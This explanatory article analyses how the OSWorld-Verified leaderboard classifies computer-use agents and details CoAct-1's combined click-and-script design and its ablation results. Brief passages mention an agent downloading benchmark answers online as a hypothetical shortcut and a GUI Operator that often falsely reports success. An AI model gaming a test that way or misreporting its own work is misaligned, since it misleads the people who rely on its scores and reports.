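# How the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard classifies computer-use agents

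## OSWorld-Verified and how it scores computer-use agents

OSWorld-Verified is a benchmark for computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a desktop computer on a person's behalf. Each task gives the agent a written request and a working machine running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, and a script checks whether the agent carried out the request. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented the original benchmark. XLANG Lab, the group at the University of Hong Kong that maintains it, released the corrected version in July 2025, together with a leaderboard of verified results. The leaderboard labels each entry as a general model, a specialized model or an agentic framework, depending on how its developers built it, and a separate column shows whether it had a "coding action". The benchmark permits more than clicking and typing, and it is hard to judge whether these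 labels show what an agent can do to the computer, or only how it was built, without first knowing what is permitted.

### One task from start to finish

Xie and colleagues illustrate the design with a task in which a user asks the agent to update a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions from a folder. Before the agent starts, a configuration file downloads the spreadsheet and the receipts onto the desktop of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that testers can reset to a saved state) and opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc, a free counterpart of Excel. The researchers chose to start the task partway through the user's work because people often want help when a program is already open or something has already gone wrong.

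The agent then receives the instruction and a screenshot and replies with an action. The environment carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. A script then brings the spreadsheet window to the front, copies the file out of the virtual machine, fetches a reference copy with the right entries, and compares listed ranges of cells in the two files.

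The score comes from a reward function r : S × A × G → [0, 1], where S is the set of states of the machine, A is the set of actions and G is the set of goals, which here are the instructions. The agent can receive a reward only at the final step. Full success earns 1, and some checks give a fraction for partial success.

The A in that formula matters for thirty tasks that are impossible, usually because the user wants a feature that the program lacks. According to OSWorld's *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation*, an agent scores 1 on an impossible task if its last action was FAIL, meaning it gave up, and 0 otherwise. On an ordinary task, a final FAIL always scores 0.

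### Only the final state counts

For all the other tasks, the script checks what the agent left behind. In one task, from a copy of the task files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the user wants the image editor GIMP to keep at least 100 undo steps. When the agent finishes, the script closes GIMP, opens its settings file and checks whether the entry for undo levels is set to 100. The script has no record of which menus the agent opened, if any.

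*OSWorld Task Examples Explanation* gives a longer example, in which a user wants to save the current web page to the desktop as a PDF without margins. The setup launches Chrome and loads the page. To check the result, the script generates its own PDF from the same address and compares it with the file at the expected location. If several outcomes would satisfy the user, a task's author can join them with "or", so that matching any one is enough.

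Epoch AI, a research group that inspected every task in the benchmark, confirms that an agent loses no points for reaching the target state through an unexpected series of actions. Its reviewers give the example of a task in which the agent must fill a spreadsheet's blank cells with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent could look at the screen once to learn which file the user means, then change the file with a short Python script and get the same score. The reviewers note that an agent could even find the benchmark's files online and download the answer, though they know of no case. This scoring is defensible for a test of whether work gets done, but a success rate by itself does not show how much of the work went through the graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, menus and buttons on the screen. This limitation is significant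 because about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, by Epoch AI's count.

### Clicks that are already code

The word "coding" on the leaderboard can mislead readers, because in OSWorld even a mouse click is written as code. The standard set of actions, or action space, consists of commands from pyautogui, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard. To click at a point on the screen, an agent sends the text `pyautogui.click(100, 200)`. Other commands drag, scroll, type text or press a combination of keys. The action space also includes three special actions, WAIT, FAIL and DONE.

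In the prompt for their first test agents, Xie and colleagues told the model to look at the screen and return only one or more lines of Python, with short pauses between them. Each reply had to work on its own because variables and functions didn't carry over from earlier replies. They also forbade two pyautogui functions, one that takes a screenshot and one that searches the screen for a given image. They included the machine's password in case the model needed administrator rights.

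This practice is still in use. An OpenAI developer guide includes an example, written for its model GPT-6 Astra, in which the model controls the desktop by running Python with pyautogui. Unlike with the first agents, variables persist from one call to the next.

The "coding" mark must mean that an agent has a separate channel for running scripts or shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without going through the screen. If writing Python were enough, nearly every entry would qualify and the column would be useless. Even this distinction is not strict, because an agent can also open a terminal through the ordinary interface. Xie and colleagues include Ctrl+Alt+T, which does this on Ubuntu, among their examples of ordinary actions.

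OSWorld also has a stricter action space, computer_13, designed for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It offers the same abilities through a closed list of 13 action types, such as CLICK, SCROLL and TYPING, each with fixed parameters, plus the same three special actions. The agent chooses from this list and writes no Python, but it can press every key that a pyautogui agent can. The later documentation adds a third option, the action format of Anthropic's computer-use tool.

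Agents also differ in what they can see. The basic observation is a screenshot of the whole desktop, by default 1920 by 1080 pixels. Developers may add or substitute the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on screen written for screen readers and similar aids, and the environment can also supply terminal output. Xie and colleagues tested their agents in four settings: the screenshot alone, the tree alone, both together, and "Set-of-Marks", in which numbered labels on the screenshot let the model name an element instead of estimating its coordinates. They argued that the screenshot alone should be the eventual standard, because some programs support the tree poorly and its text can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). According to the documentation, fetching the tree takes about ten seconds on average and sometimes several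 minutes, and the maintainers hope to phase it out.

### The tasks and the human score

The benchmark has 369 tasks on Ubuntu. Of these, 101 require work across several applications, such as taking charts out of emailed documents and uploading them to an online folder. The rest use the LibreOffice programs for spreadsheets, slides and text (117 tasks), the Chrome browser (46), GIMP (26), the operating system itself (24), the code editor VS Code (23), the video player VLC (17) or the email program Thunderbird (15). Most tasks came from forums, tutorials and help pages where people had asked how to do them. Another 84 came from earlier benchmarks, including one that pairs English requests with shell commands.

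Eight of the 369 tasks depend on Google Drive, and Google's security checks often stop them from loading. Developers may leave these out and run the other 361. Both versions are valid for the leaderboard, though the guide *Run OSWorld* asks developers to state which one they used. The eight tasks make up about 2% of the total, so leaving them out can move a score by a point or two, enough to change the order of agents with similar scores.

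To get a human baseline, Xie and colleagues gave every task to computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the programs before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. The best AI result in the paper was 12.24%, from GPT-4 using the accessibility tree without screenshots. The best agent using only screenshots completed 5.8%.

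Those figures are now out of date. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of 7 August 2026, ranks an agentic framework called Intelligence-Indeed Agent first, with 90.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 second, with 86.0%. Both scores are well above the students' 72.36%. However, the students were unfamiliar with the software and worked on the 2024 version of the tasks, some of which were ambiguous or broken, so their score is not a ceiling on human ability. XLANG Lab carried it over from the original study when it released the corrected version.

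### The July 2025 revision

OSWorld's creators spent over 400 hours on checks before its first release, but over the next 15 months AI companies and other users reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people worked through them in roughly two months.

Some tasks broke because websites changed their layout, blocked automated visitors or removed a feature the task relied on. For example, speedtest.net dropped its option to export results as a file. Other faults were in the tasks themselves. A request for a "green background" didn't specify the shade. A request to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document didn't specify whether the blank line between them should change too, and the old script rejected one of the two answers. OSWorld had also marked certain changes to the VS Code background as impossible, but agents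 made them by installing an extension.

XLANG Lab says it mostly repaired the checking scripts and reworded instructions only where necessary, to keep old and new scores continuous. The scripts now accept a range of colours, more than one reference answer, or small differences in formatting. Epoch AI's reviewers, however, say the July update changed most of the task instructions and later edits changed about another 10%, which is hard to reconcile with XLANG Lab's account. XLANG Lab tells developers to compare results from the new version with other results from the new version, which seems right on either account.

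Epoch AI judged that, despite the repairs, about 10% of the tasks in the version it reviewed still had serious errors, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks. In one task, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" on an enlarged spreadsheet, but the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. Such errors make a gap of a few points near the top of the leaderboard hard to interpret, though they do not set an exact upper limit on scores, because some faulty scripts are too lenient and others too strict.

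Before the revision, developers ran the virtual machines on their own computers, where a full evaluation could take more than ten hours. A slow computer could also lower the score, because programs had not finished loading when the agent acted. XLANG Lab now offers a setup on Amazon's cloud service that runs up to 50 virtual machines at once and finishes within an hour. Developers can still test locally.

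### How an entry becomes verified

Testing was centralized more to keep scores comparable than to save time. XLANG Lab argues that when developers ran the benchmark themselves, they had little reason to report faulty tasks. It was easier to fix a task privately or adjust the environment until the score improved, so published scores gradually stopped measuring the same thing. For example, OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information*, a note on how the company tested its computer-using agent, reports that OpenAI ran OSWorld with the dock (the bar of application icons) on the right side of the screen instead of the left, after finding that this slightly improved performance. The change wasn't dishonest, but it meant that a competitor who left the dock in place was taking a slightly different test.

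A developer who wants a verified result must arrange a meeting with the maintainers, who then run the agent themselves and report the score. The developer must provide the agent's code, written to fit the OSWorld framework, and let the maintainers publish it with a report explaining how the agent works. Access to the underlying model may stay private. The maintainers also publish the trajectories of verified runs, which are step-by-step records of each agent's observations and actions. The project's website, *OSWorld*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, lists self-reported scores on a separate page.

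As an exception, a "trusted institution" may run the test itself and send the maintainers its monitoring data and trajectories. The word "verified" therefore covers two different kinds of evidence, and the columns that Yutori reproduces do not show which kind supports a given score. The published code and trajectories are more useful than the score for learning what an agent could do to the computer, because they can show whether it had a shell and whether it used one.

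### Step budgets

One more setting has a large effect on the numbers. The step budget is the maximum number of actions an agent may take on a task. Xie and colleagues allowed 15. Most verified entries use 15, 50 or 100, with a few at 30 or 150, and the maintainers list the same model separately for each budget. Yutori's copy includes these verified success rates:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
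| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenCUA-72B (preview) | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 20 points higher with the largest step budget than with the smallest, a bigger difference than the gap between many rival systems. OpenCUA, an open model trained for computer use, gains almost nothing after 50 steps. Claude Sonnet 4's score drops slightly, but this may well be noise, since each of its figures comes from a single run and entries with repeated runs show standard deviations of up to 2.2 points.

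It is a little odd that 100 steps help so much, since according to Epoch AI most tasks need fewer than ten clicks, text entries or key presses if one knows how to do them. Presumably the agents spend the remaining steps looking around and undoing mistakes. The amount of work in a step also varies. In the original setup, one reply could contain several lines of pyautogui code and still count as one step, and a script that rewrites a whole spreadsheet column does in one action what might take dozens through the GUI. Two entries with the same 100-step budget may therefore be able to do quite different amounts of work.

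## The three approach types and the separate mark for coding actions

Every verified entry has an "approach type", and the benchmark's website explains the three types alongside the results. Xie and colleagues define a general model as one with broad abilities, including computer use, which a developer can bring out by prompting. The same model can still hold a conversation or write code. A specialized model is trained specifically to operate a computer. Its other abilities are "out of scope", and the developer's reports don't emphasize them. An agentic framework combines one or more models, general or specialized, in a structured workflow. Commonly, a model from OpenAI's GPT family is the planner, which chooses the next action, and a proprietary or task-specific model is the grounder, which finds where on the screen to perform it. The maintainers promise to add new types as they emerge,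 but the site had these three by November 2025 and still had only three in August 2026.

None of the definitions mentions the action space. Code appears once, as an example of what else a general model can do, but this refers to writing a program on request. Whether the program runs on the virtual machine depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and carries out its actions. Under these definitions, a developer could give a general model a shell, or remove the shell from a framework, without changing the approach type.

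The definitions also rest on different properties: how broad a model's abilities are, what its developer trained it for, and how many parts the system has. It is unclear which label a model should get if it has broad abilities but was also trained heavily in computer use. The remark about reports makes this worse, because "specialized" then depends partly on what a developer chose to write about.

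### The three yes/no columns

The official workbook has three more columns, "A11y tree", "Coding action" and "Multi-rollout", which record some of what the types leave out. The counts below come from the copy kept by Yutori, a company that builds computer-use agents but has no entry in the table. The copy includes a checksum of the source file, so anyone with the official workbook can confirm that the copy comes from the same revision.

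Only two of the 110 rows have a "Yes" for the accessibility tree, and both belong to the first version of AutoGLM-OS, a specialized model trained to use code as well as the screen.

"Multi-rollout" means that the system made several complete attempts at each task and chose one. Only two rows are multi-rollout, both for Agent S3, a framework from the company Simular, with ten attempts per task. This is easy to confuse with the neighbouring "Runs" column, which counts how many times testers repeated the whole evaluation. Another Agent S3 row has ten runs but a "No" for multi-rollout, because the agent attempted each task only once per run.

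The coding-action column matters much more because 26 rows have a "Yes", but XLANG Lab does not appear to have published a definition of the term. The website defines only the approach types. The OSWorld user guide doesn't include a rule about action spaces or information about who assigns the mark. The columns also have no published date, but XLANG Lab did not mention them in its July 2025 announcement, and they were in the workbook by 7 August 2026.

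The mark's meaning has to be inferred from how the maintainers apply it. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a computer-use model from the Chinese company Meituan, notes that OpenCUA-72B acts through the standard pyautogui format. All of OpenCUA's rows have a "No", which confirms that writing mouse and keyboard commands in Python is not enough for a "Yes". Among other things, it is unclear whether a "Yes" means that the agent used the coding channel or merely had access to it, and whether a tool with a few fixed functions for editing spreadsheets would count.

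Two entries with a "No" can also have different action spaces. The leaderboard has no column for an agent's mouse and keyboard actions, though they can matter a good deal. EvoCUA has mouse actions, keyboard actions, and controls to wait and to end the task. When Xue and colleagues refined the definitions of these actions, the success rate rose by 4.84 percentage points, a larger gain than from any later stage of training. One change split each key press into "key down" and "key up", which lets the model hold Shift while it selects several items. They report that without such operations, or without a triple click, some complex spreadsheet editing is effectively impossible.

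### The "Foundation E2E GUI" view

Yutori's copy begins with a shorter table called "Foundation E2E GUI". Its description limits it to general and specialized models "without extra accessibility-tree or coding-action channels". "E2E" stands for "end to end", which here presumably means that a single model takes in the screenshot and outputs the action. XLANG Lab's July 2025 post doesn't mention this table either, so it's unclear whether the wording is XLANG Lab's or Yutori's.

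To appear, an entry must be a model rather than a framework, and it must use neither the accessibility tree nor coding actions. Of the 110 rows, 68 qualify. In practice the accessibility tree condition excludes no additional rows, since the two AutoGLM-OS rows that have the tree also have a coding action. The description doesn't mention multiple rollouts, but no general or specialized model has used them so far.

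The view leaves out some agents that work only through the graphical interface, though its name could suggest that it includes them all. Another 16 rows have neither a coding action nor the accessibility tree, but are excluded because they are frameworks. One is UiPath Screen Agent with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 67.1%. With these rows included, 84 entries were limited to the screen. The view's 68 rows are suited to the narrower question of how well a single model does with the screen alone.

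The word "foundation" is no more reliable as a guide to what an agent can do. In the July 2025 post, XLANG Lab contrasts "foundation models" with specialized ones, whereas the view includes both. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) uses the phrase "foundation GUI agents" in its title for a system that also issues commands directly to the operating system. Command-line actions made up 40.7% of Qwen-UI-Agent's actions on OSWorld-Verified, where its developers report a score of 79.5%. The August workbook has no entry for the agent. If the maintainers added one, they would presumably enter "Yes" for coding actions, so the agent would not appear under "Foundation E2E GUI" despite the report's title.

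### Approach type against coding action

The following table counts the rows in the August 2026 copy. The figures in parentheses are the numbers of differently named entries.

| Approach type | No coding action | Best score | Coding action | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General model | 36 rows (23) | 86.0%, Claude Fable 5 | 1 row (1) | 82.8%, Coasty CUA v1 |
| Specialized model | 32 rows (16) | 80.4%, Holo3-35B-A3B | 4 rows (2) | 48.0%, AutoGLM-OS |
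| Agentic framework | 16 rows (8) | 67.1%, UiPath Screen Agent | 21 rows (16) | 90.2%, Intelligence-Indeed Agent |

There are more rows than systems because the maintainers list a system once for each step budget. CoAct-1, a framework that adds a programmer to a screen operator, has four rows, for 15, 50, 100 and 150 steps. The five OpenCUA models account for 15 of the 36 specialized rows. The four specialized rows with a coding action are two versions of AutoGLM-OS with two step budgets each, so they are not four independent examples of the combination.

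Counting names instead of rows removes the repeats due to different step budgets, but it can still count one system more than once. Agent S3, for example, has four names, depending on the models it uses and the number of attempts. By either count, coding actions are common among frameworks and rare among single models. They appear in 21 of 37 framework rows (16 of 24 names), compared with 5 of 73 rows (3 of 42 names) for general and specialized models combined.

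The association between frameworks and coding actions has become much stronger over time. Of the 30 framework rows dated 2025, 14 have a coding action. All seven framework rows dated 2026 have one, while 13 of the 14 single-model rows from that year do not. The exception is Coasty CUA v1, which the leaderboard labels a general model. Among recent entries, someone who took "agentic framework" to mean "can run code" would almost always be right, even though the definition has nothing to do with code. It is therefore hard to learn anything about workflows from the 2026 results, because comparing frameworks with models nearly always also means comparing agents that have a coding action with agents that don't.

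Readers face the same problem when researchers copy the approach types without the coding column. *LLM-as-Code* (2026), a paper about a way of programming agents, includes a table of leaderboard results from June 2026 with each entry's type and step budget. The table lists UiPath Screen Agent, HIPPO Agent and Agent S3 all as "agentic framework", although only the last two have coding actions. Two of the Agent S3 entries also chose among ten attempts, which a reader could only guess from the "N=10" in their names.

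The coding column alone is not enough to estimate how much a coding action helps. Epoch AI observed, when the best scores were just under 70%, that entries with code execution tools did considerably better than GUI-only agents. In the August 2026 copy, the median score is about 62% for rows with a coding action and 36% for rows without one. But the rows without one include many small open models from July 2025, often with only 15 steps, which would have scored poorly against the newest systems even with a shell. The difference is much less clear at the top of the leaderboard, where four of the eight highest rows have a coding action.

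### One model in three configurations

A comparison within one model avoids part of this difficulty. OpenAI's o3 appears on the leaderboard by itself, in a framework with the grounder Jedi-7B, and in GTA1, a framework that has both a grounder and a coding action. These are the results by step budget:

| Configuration | Approach type | Coding action | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
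| o3 alone | General model | No | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Jedi-7B with o3 | Agentic framework | No | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| GTA1 with o3 | Agentic framework | Yes | not listed | 48.6% | 53.1% |

Adding the grounder changes the agent's approach type, though the agent still acts only through the screen. o3 could already click any point, and the grounder presumably helps it hit the right button more often. Adding a coding action gives the agent a new way to act on the computer, but the type stays the same, and only the separate column shows the change. In this example, at least, a reader needs both classifications to see both changes.

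With 100 steps, the framework with Jedi-7B scored 28 points more than o3 alone, and neither used a coding action. The difference between the two frameworks is small and inconsistent, with GTA1 2.1 points ahead at 100 steps and 2.0 points behind at 50. This difference does not measure what the coding action contributes, because GTA1 also has its own grounder and workflow, and every figure in the table comes from a single run. Separating the effect of the framework from that of the coding action would require testing the same grounder and workflow with and without the coding action, and also o3 alone with a coding action, which nobody has entered.

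The GUI-Owl models from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab also show that the type belongs to a configuration, not a model. GUI-Owl-7B is listed as a specialized model. The larger GUI-Owl-32B is listed inside a framework, Mobile-Agent-v3, which determines the label. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025), the paper on these models, also reports that GUI-Owl-32B scored 48.4% on a subset of OSWorld-Verified inside a rival framework, Agent S2. Its leaderboard score inside Mobile-Agent-v3 is 38.9%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ.

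### EvoCUA and UI-TARS as general models

The labels discussed so far are consistent with the definitions, but the line between general and specialized models seems less so. EvoCUA is the clearest case. Xue and colleagues call it a "native computer use agent". They started from Qwen3-VL, a general model that accepts images and text, and trained it further on computer tasks that another AI system had generated along with scripts to check the results. EvoCUA learned from its successful attempts and from corrections to its failed ones. The leaderboard lists all three versions as general models, although EvoCUA sounds like a model trained specifically to operate a computer.

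Some evidence supports the label. Meituan describes *EvoCUA* (2026) as a "general-purpose multimodal model" in its code repository. To preserve the base model's wider abilities, Xue and colleagues added training material on science, reading text in images and general reasoning, in about the same quantity as the computer-use examples from the first stage of training. They also tested the resulting model on general benchmarks.

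The 32-billion-parameter EvoCUA scored 68.1% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, down from 78.1% for the Qwen3-VL model it started from. Meituan's statement in the repository that the training works "without degrading general performance" is therefore wrong for this version, which has EvoCUA's best leaderboard score. The statement is roughly right for an experimental version based on OpenCUA-72B, whose MMMU score fell only from 60.7% to 59.2%. Xue and colleagues attribute the larger loss to general training data that lacked the step-by-step reasoning Qwen3-VL was trained on, and they expect better data to correct it.

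Including general data in training can't be what separates general models from specialized ones, because *OpenCUA* (2025) also reports a benefit from including general text, and the leaderboard labels OpenCUA specialized. EvoCUA may inherit its label from Qwen3-VL. If so, the same training would produce a general model from Qwen3-VL and a specialized one from OpenCUA, and the label would mainly describe the model the developers started with. The published definitions do not settle the question.

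The labels vary within UI-TARS, a family of computer-use models from ByteDance. The leaderboard lists UI-TARS-72B-DPO and UI-TARS-1.5-7B as specialized, UI-TARS-250705 as general, and the later UI-TARS-2 as specialized, even though the workbook links the last two to the same paper. A January 2026 results table by Xue and colleagues lists UI-TARS-2 as general, so either the maintainers changed its label afterwards or the table was wrong.

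XLANG Lab's July 2025 post describes UI-TARS as a specialized computer-use model with a score of 40.0%, but no UI-TARS row in the workbook has that score. A row for Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro, another ByteDance model, does, and the leaderboard classifies that model as general. XLANG Lab may well have meant that result.

All of these EvoCUA and UI-TARS entries are marked "No" for coding action, so moving them between "general" and "specialized" would not change what the leaderboard records about their access to the computer. But it would change any comparison of the two types.

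### The performance tiers of July 2025

XLANG Lab made such a comparison in the same post, describing three tiers: agentic frameworks at 45–61%, "advanced foundation models" at 35–44%, and specialized models at 25–40%. It concluded that a sophisticated workflow can greatly improve the performance of a reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before it answers), even one not trained specifically for computer use.

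The uncertain labels affect the tiers. The upper limit for specialized models, 40%, matches the score that XLANG Lab attributed to UI-TARS. If that score was the Doubao result, and the model is classified as general, as it is in the workbook, then the best specialized model from the launch is OpenCUA-32B, with 34.8%. Relabeling alone would then remove the overlap between the two lower tiers.

The ranges also leave out weaker entries. Among the general models in the July 2025 results, o3 on its own reached 23.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 5.0%, both well below the stated range of 35–44%. Jedi-7B with GPT-4o, a framework, reached 29.3%. The ranges describe the stronger systems of each type rather than typical scores.

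More important, systems in different tiers differ in more than type. The choice of model matters a great deal. Jedi-7B scored 51.0% with o3 as its planner, almost 22 points more than with GPT-4o, a difference larger than the whole range XLANG Lab gives for frameworks. Step budgets differ too. The top figure, 61%, belongs to CoAct-1 with 150 steps, while none of the general or specialized models had more than 100. (The workbook dates that result to 4 August, so XLANG Lab must have updated its post after publication.) CoAct-1 and GTA1 also had a coding action, whereas the other frameworks in the tier, Agent S2.5, Agent S2 and Jedi-7B with o3, did not.

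XLANG Lab's conclusion about workflows may still be right. The results for o3 with and without Jedi-7B are much better evidence for it than the tiers, because the model and the step budget stay the same. The order of the tiers has since changed. Among entries without a coding action in the August 2026 copy, the best general model scores 86.0%, the best specialized model 80.4%, and the best framework 67.1%. This ranking doesn't isolate the effect of system type either, because the framework's result dates from December 2025 and relies on Claude Opus 4.5, and no one has since entered a framework without a coding action.

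## CoAct-1: a framework that adds a programmer to a screen operator

CoAct-1 is an agentic framework in which one part clicks and types and another writes and runs scripts. Researchers at Salesforce, the University of Southern California and the University of Washington built it, and in August 2025 it took first place on the leaderboard with 60.8%. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai et al., 2025) reports tests of the system without scripts and, separately, without clicks. The leaderboard has no such comparison because nobody has entered the same workflow both with and without a coding action. ICLR, a machine learning conference, published *CoAct-1* in 2026.

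### How the system divides a task

Song and colleagues designed CoAct-1 in response to frameworks that pair a planner with a grounder. In their view, a better planner chooses better actions but must still carry them out by clicking through menus and typing into fields, and one wrong click can ruin a long task. They wanted to give the planner another way to carry out tasks.

CoAct-1's planner, the Orchestrator, runs on OpenAI's o3. It reads the request, looks at a screenshot and breaks the work into subtasks, but it can't act on the computer itself. It gives each subtask to one of two helpers. The Programmer, which runs on the smaller o4-mini, writes scripts in Python or in Bash, the language of the Linux command line. The GUI Operator, which runs on computer-use-preview, an OpenAI model trained to operate a computer, performs one mouse or keyboard action at a time.

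Suppose a user wants every image in a set of nested folders resized and packed into one archive, a job that Song and colleagues consider badly suited to clicking. The Orchestrator would describe the screen, write a plan and call the Programmer with the relevant file paths. The Programmer would write and run a script, read the output and fix any errors, for up to 20 rounds. A separate summarizer, also running on o4-mini, would then condense the log into a report on the commands, the changed files and any remaining errors. The Orchestrator could next ask the GUI Operator to open the folder, and would receive a screenshot afterward.

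The GUI Operator can take at most 25 actions on each subtask, and the Orchestrator has at most 15 rounds. If the Orchestrator decides a task is impossible, it replies INFEASIBLE. The harness converts this reply into the FAIL action, which earns a point on OSWorld's impossible tasks.

The helpers don't share their histories, and each one's memory is cleared after every subtask. This keeps the Orchestrator's context short but hides some mistakes from it. Song and colleagues describe a case in which the GUI Operator mistypes a value in a spreadsheet and then scrolls down. The final screenshot doesn't show the wrong cell, so the Orchestrator can't detect the error.

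The Orchestrator's prompt also limits its choice of helper. For file operations, such as changing a spreadsheet, it must try the Programmer first. The prompt also requires it to name new spreadsheet sheets in sequence, as "Sheet1", "Sheet2" and so on. This naming rule seems to have been written with OSWorld's checking scripts in mind, and it may not help on other work.

### The remote code interpreter

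OSWorld already had a server through which a harness could control the virtual machine over a network. Song and colleagues added a remote code interpreter, which accepts long Python or Bash scripts, runs them on the machine and returns the result as text. The Programmer works only through this interpreter. It receives printed output and error messages but no screenshots, so it depends on the Orchestrator for the name and location of the open file.

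The Programmer's prompt includes the administrator password and an instruction to install any missing software package. Song and colleagues gave it no ready-made functions for particular programs, so it writes its own code for each subtask. CoAct-1 therefore has as strong a case as any entry for a "Yes" for coding action.

Changing files with scripts also creates a problem that a GUI-only agent doesn't have, because a program that already has the file open keeps showing the old version. The Orchestrator's prompt therefore tells it to have the GUI Operator reopen the file, and then to check the result itself. Song and colleagues added this check because the GUI Operator often hallucinated that it had succeeded.

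Scripting can also introduce its own kinds of mistakes. In one task, the user wanted the code editor VS Code to hide all folders named `__pycache__`. The Programmer changed the setting only for the current project, but the checking script looked in the user's global settings. In another, the user wanted the cursor to stay in the debug console during debugging. The Programmer searched the settings for words like "debug" and "console" and missed the right setting, whose name refers to the editor and to breaks in execution.

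### The hybrid action space

Song and colleagues write CoAct-1's action space as

A = A_GUI ∪ A_Code

A_GUI is the set of actions on the graphical interface, such as clicks and key presses. A_Code is the set of Python and Bash scripts that act directly on the operating system. The symbol ∪ means "union", so at each step the agent may take an action from either set.

The CoAct-1 paper describes the agent's behaviour as a policy π(a_t | H_t, G), the probability of each action a_t at step t given the user's goal G and the history H_t of earlier observations and actions. In CoAct-1 this policy has two levels. The Orchestrator's policy, π_orch, picks a helper, and the helper's own policy, π_GUI or π_Code, picks the action.

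CoAct-1 is a framework only because of its two-level policy. The formula for the action space would be the same if one model chose every action, and *OS-Helix* (2026) uses nearly the same formula for a single model trained to choose among GUI actions, Python or Bash code, and a few "meta" actions such as ending the task. Each piece of code runs in a fresh process, and the model receives the output before its next decision.

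The formula also doesn't specify how powerful the code is. *OS-Wizard* (2026) also defines A = A_GUI ∪ A_Code, but its A_Code contains commands specific to each application, which a user could enter through the application's own interface. These commands give the agent no privileged access, whereas CoAct-1's Programmer can rewrite any file and install software. Both systems have a hybrid action space, so both would presumably get a "Yes" in a yes/no column.

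A GUI-only agent can also type scripts into a terminal window, so A_Code mostly adds convenience and reliability. The Programmer sends a long script in one action and gets the output back as text, while a GUI-only agent has to find the terminal, type the script without errors and read the output from a screenshot.

### The system without code and without clicks

To measure what each channel contributes, Song and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much they matter. These are the results on OSWorld:

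| Configuration | Success rate | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code only | 35.73% | 1.14 |
| GUI only | 50.68% | 11.20 |
| Both | 60.76% | 10.15 |

Adding the Programmer to the GUI-only version raised the success rate by about ten points, or roughly 37 tasks. This is good evidence that the action space matters within one framework. Each configuration seems to have had only one run, but the largest standard deviation among repeated entries on the leaderboard is 2.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

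Perhaps more surprisingly, the code-only agent, which never clicks anything, can apparently do more than a third of a benchmark designed for graphical interfaces. Some of these successes may be impossible tasks, which require only that the agent give up. But OSWorld has just 30 of those, about 8% of its tasks, so scripts must have solved most of the rest.

CoAct-1 did well in the categories where files and settings matter most. It completed 70.21% of the tasks in the spreadsheet program Calc, 78.26% of those in VS Code and 47.88% of those that involve several applications. Song and colleagues attribute its lead over earlier systems in these categories to the Programmer's scripts.

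Code brought no visible benefit on operating-system tasks, such as changing system settings, although they seem well suited to it. The GUI-only version solved 19 of the 24 tasks (79.16%) and the hybrid solved 18 (75.00%), a difference far too small to show that code does harm. Song and colleagues found that the hybrid used code for a large share of the tasks it solved in this category. A likely reason for the lack of benefit is that the GUI Operator can also use a terminal, and its prompt contains the administrator password.

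In its July 2025 post, XLANG Lab credits the success of CoAct-1 and similar systems to reasoning models and "sophisticated orchestration layers", but doesn't mention that CoAct-1 can run code. The ablation suggests that this explanation is incomplete, though not wrong. According to Yutori's copy of the leaderboard, computer-use-preview scores 30.5% by itself with 100 steps. CoAct-1's GUI-only version uses the same model to operate the screen, presumably still under the Orchestrator's direction, and scores 50.68%. Orchestration would then account for about 20 points and code for another ten. This split is rough because the figures come from separate evaluations.

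Without the Programmer, CoAct-1 did no better than its rivals. It scored 50.68%, almost the same as the 51.0% of Jedi-7B with o3 and about five points below Agent S2.5 with o3, another framework without a coding action.

### How much depends on the Programmer's model

The size of the gain depends heavily on which model writes the code. Song and colleagues tried three combinations, all with computer-use-preview as the GUI Operator:

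| Orchestrator | Programmer | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 47.41% |
| o3 | o3 | 53.12% |
| o3 | o4-mini | 60.76% |

Replacing o3 with o4-mini as the Programmer added 7.6 points, even though o4-mini is the smaller model. Song and colleagues describe this as an upgrade but don't explain why it helped so much. With o3 in both roles, the hybrid beat the GUI-only version by only 2.4 points, which could easily be noise. The ten-point figure is therefore the gain from the best combination they tried, and another competent Programmer might have added much less.

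The version that used o4-mini for both roles had a coding action but still scored below the GUI-only version. If the GUI-only version kept o3 as its Orchestrator, the coding action did not make up for the weaker planner.

All of these models date from the first half of 2025, and the GUI Operator was weak by current standards. It completed about 30% of the tasks by itself, which left many failures for scripts to fix. Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% without a coding action, so scripts could add at most 14 points. Song and colleagues expected CoAct-1 to improve with a stronger GUI Operator but lacked the computing resources to test any of the open models they had in mind. It is unknown whether the Programmer would still add ten points to a system with a stronger GUI Operator.

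### What one script does to the number of steps

Some tasks take more clicks as they get larger. If a spreadsheet has 40 blank cells to fill and the agent doesn't know a command that fills them together, it must select and type into each one. A script can fill 40 cells, or 4,000, in a single action.

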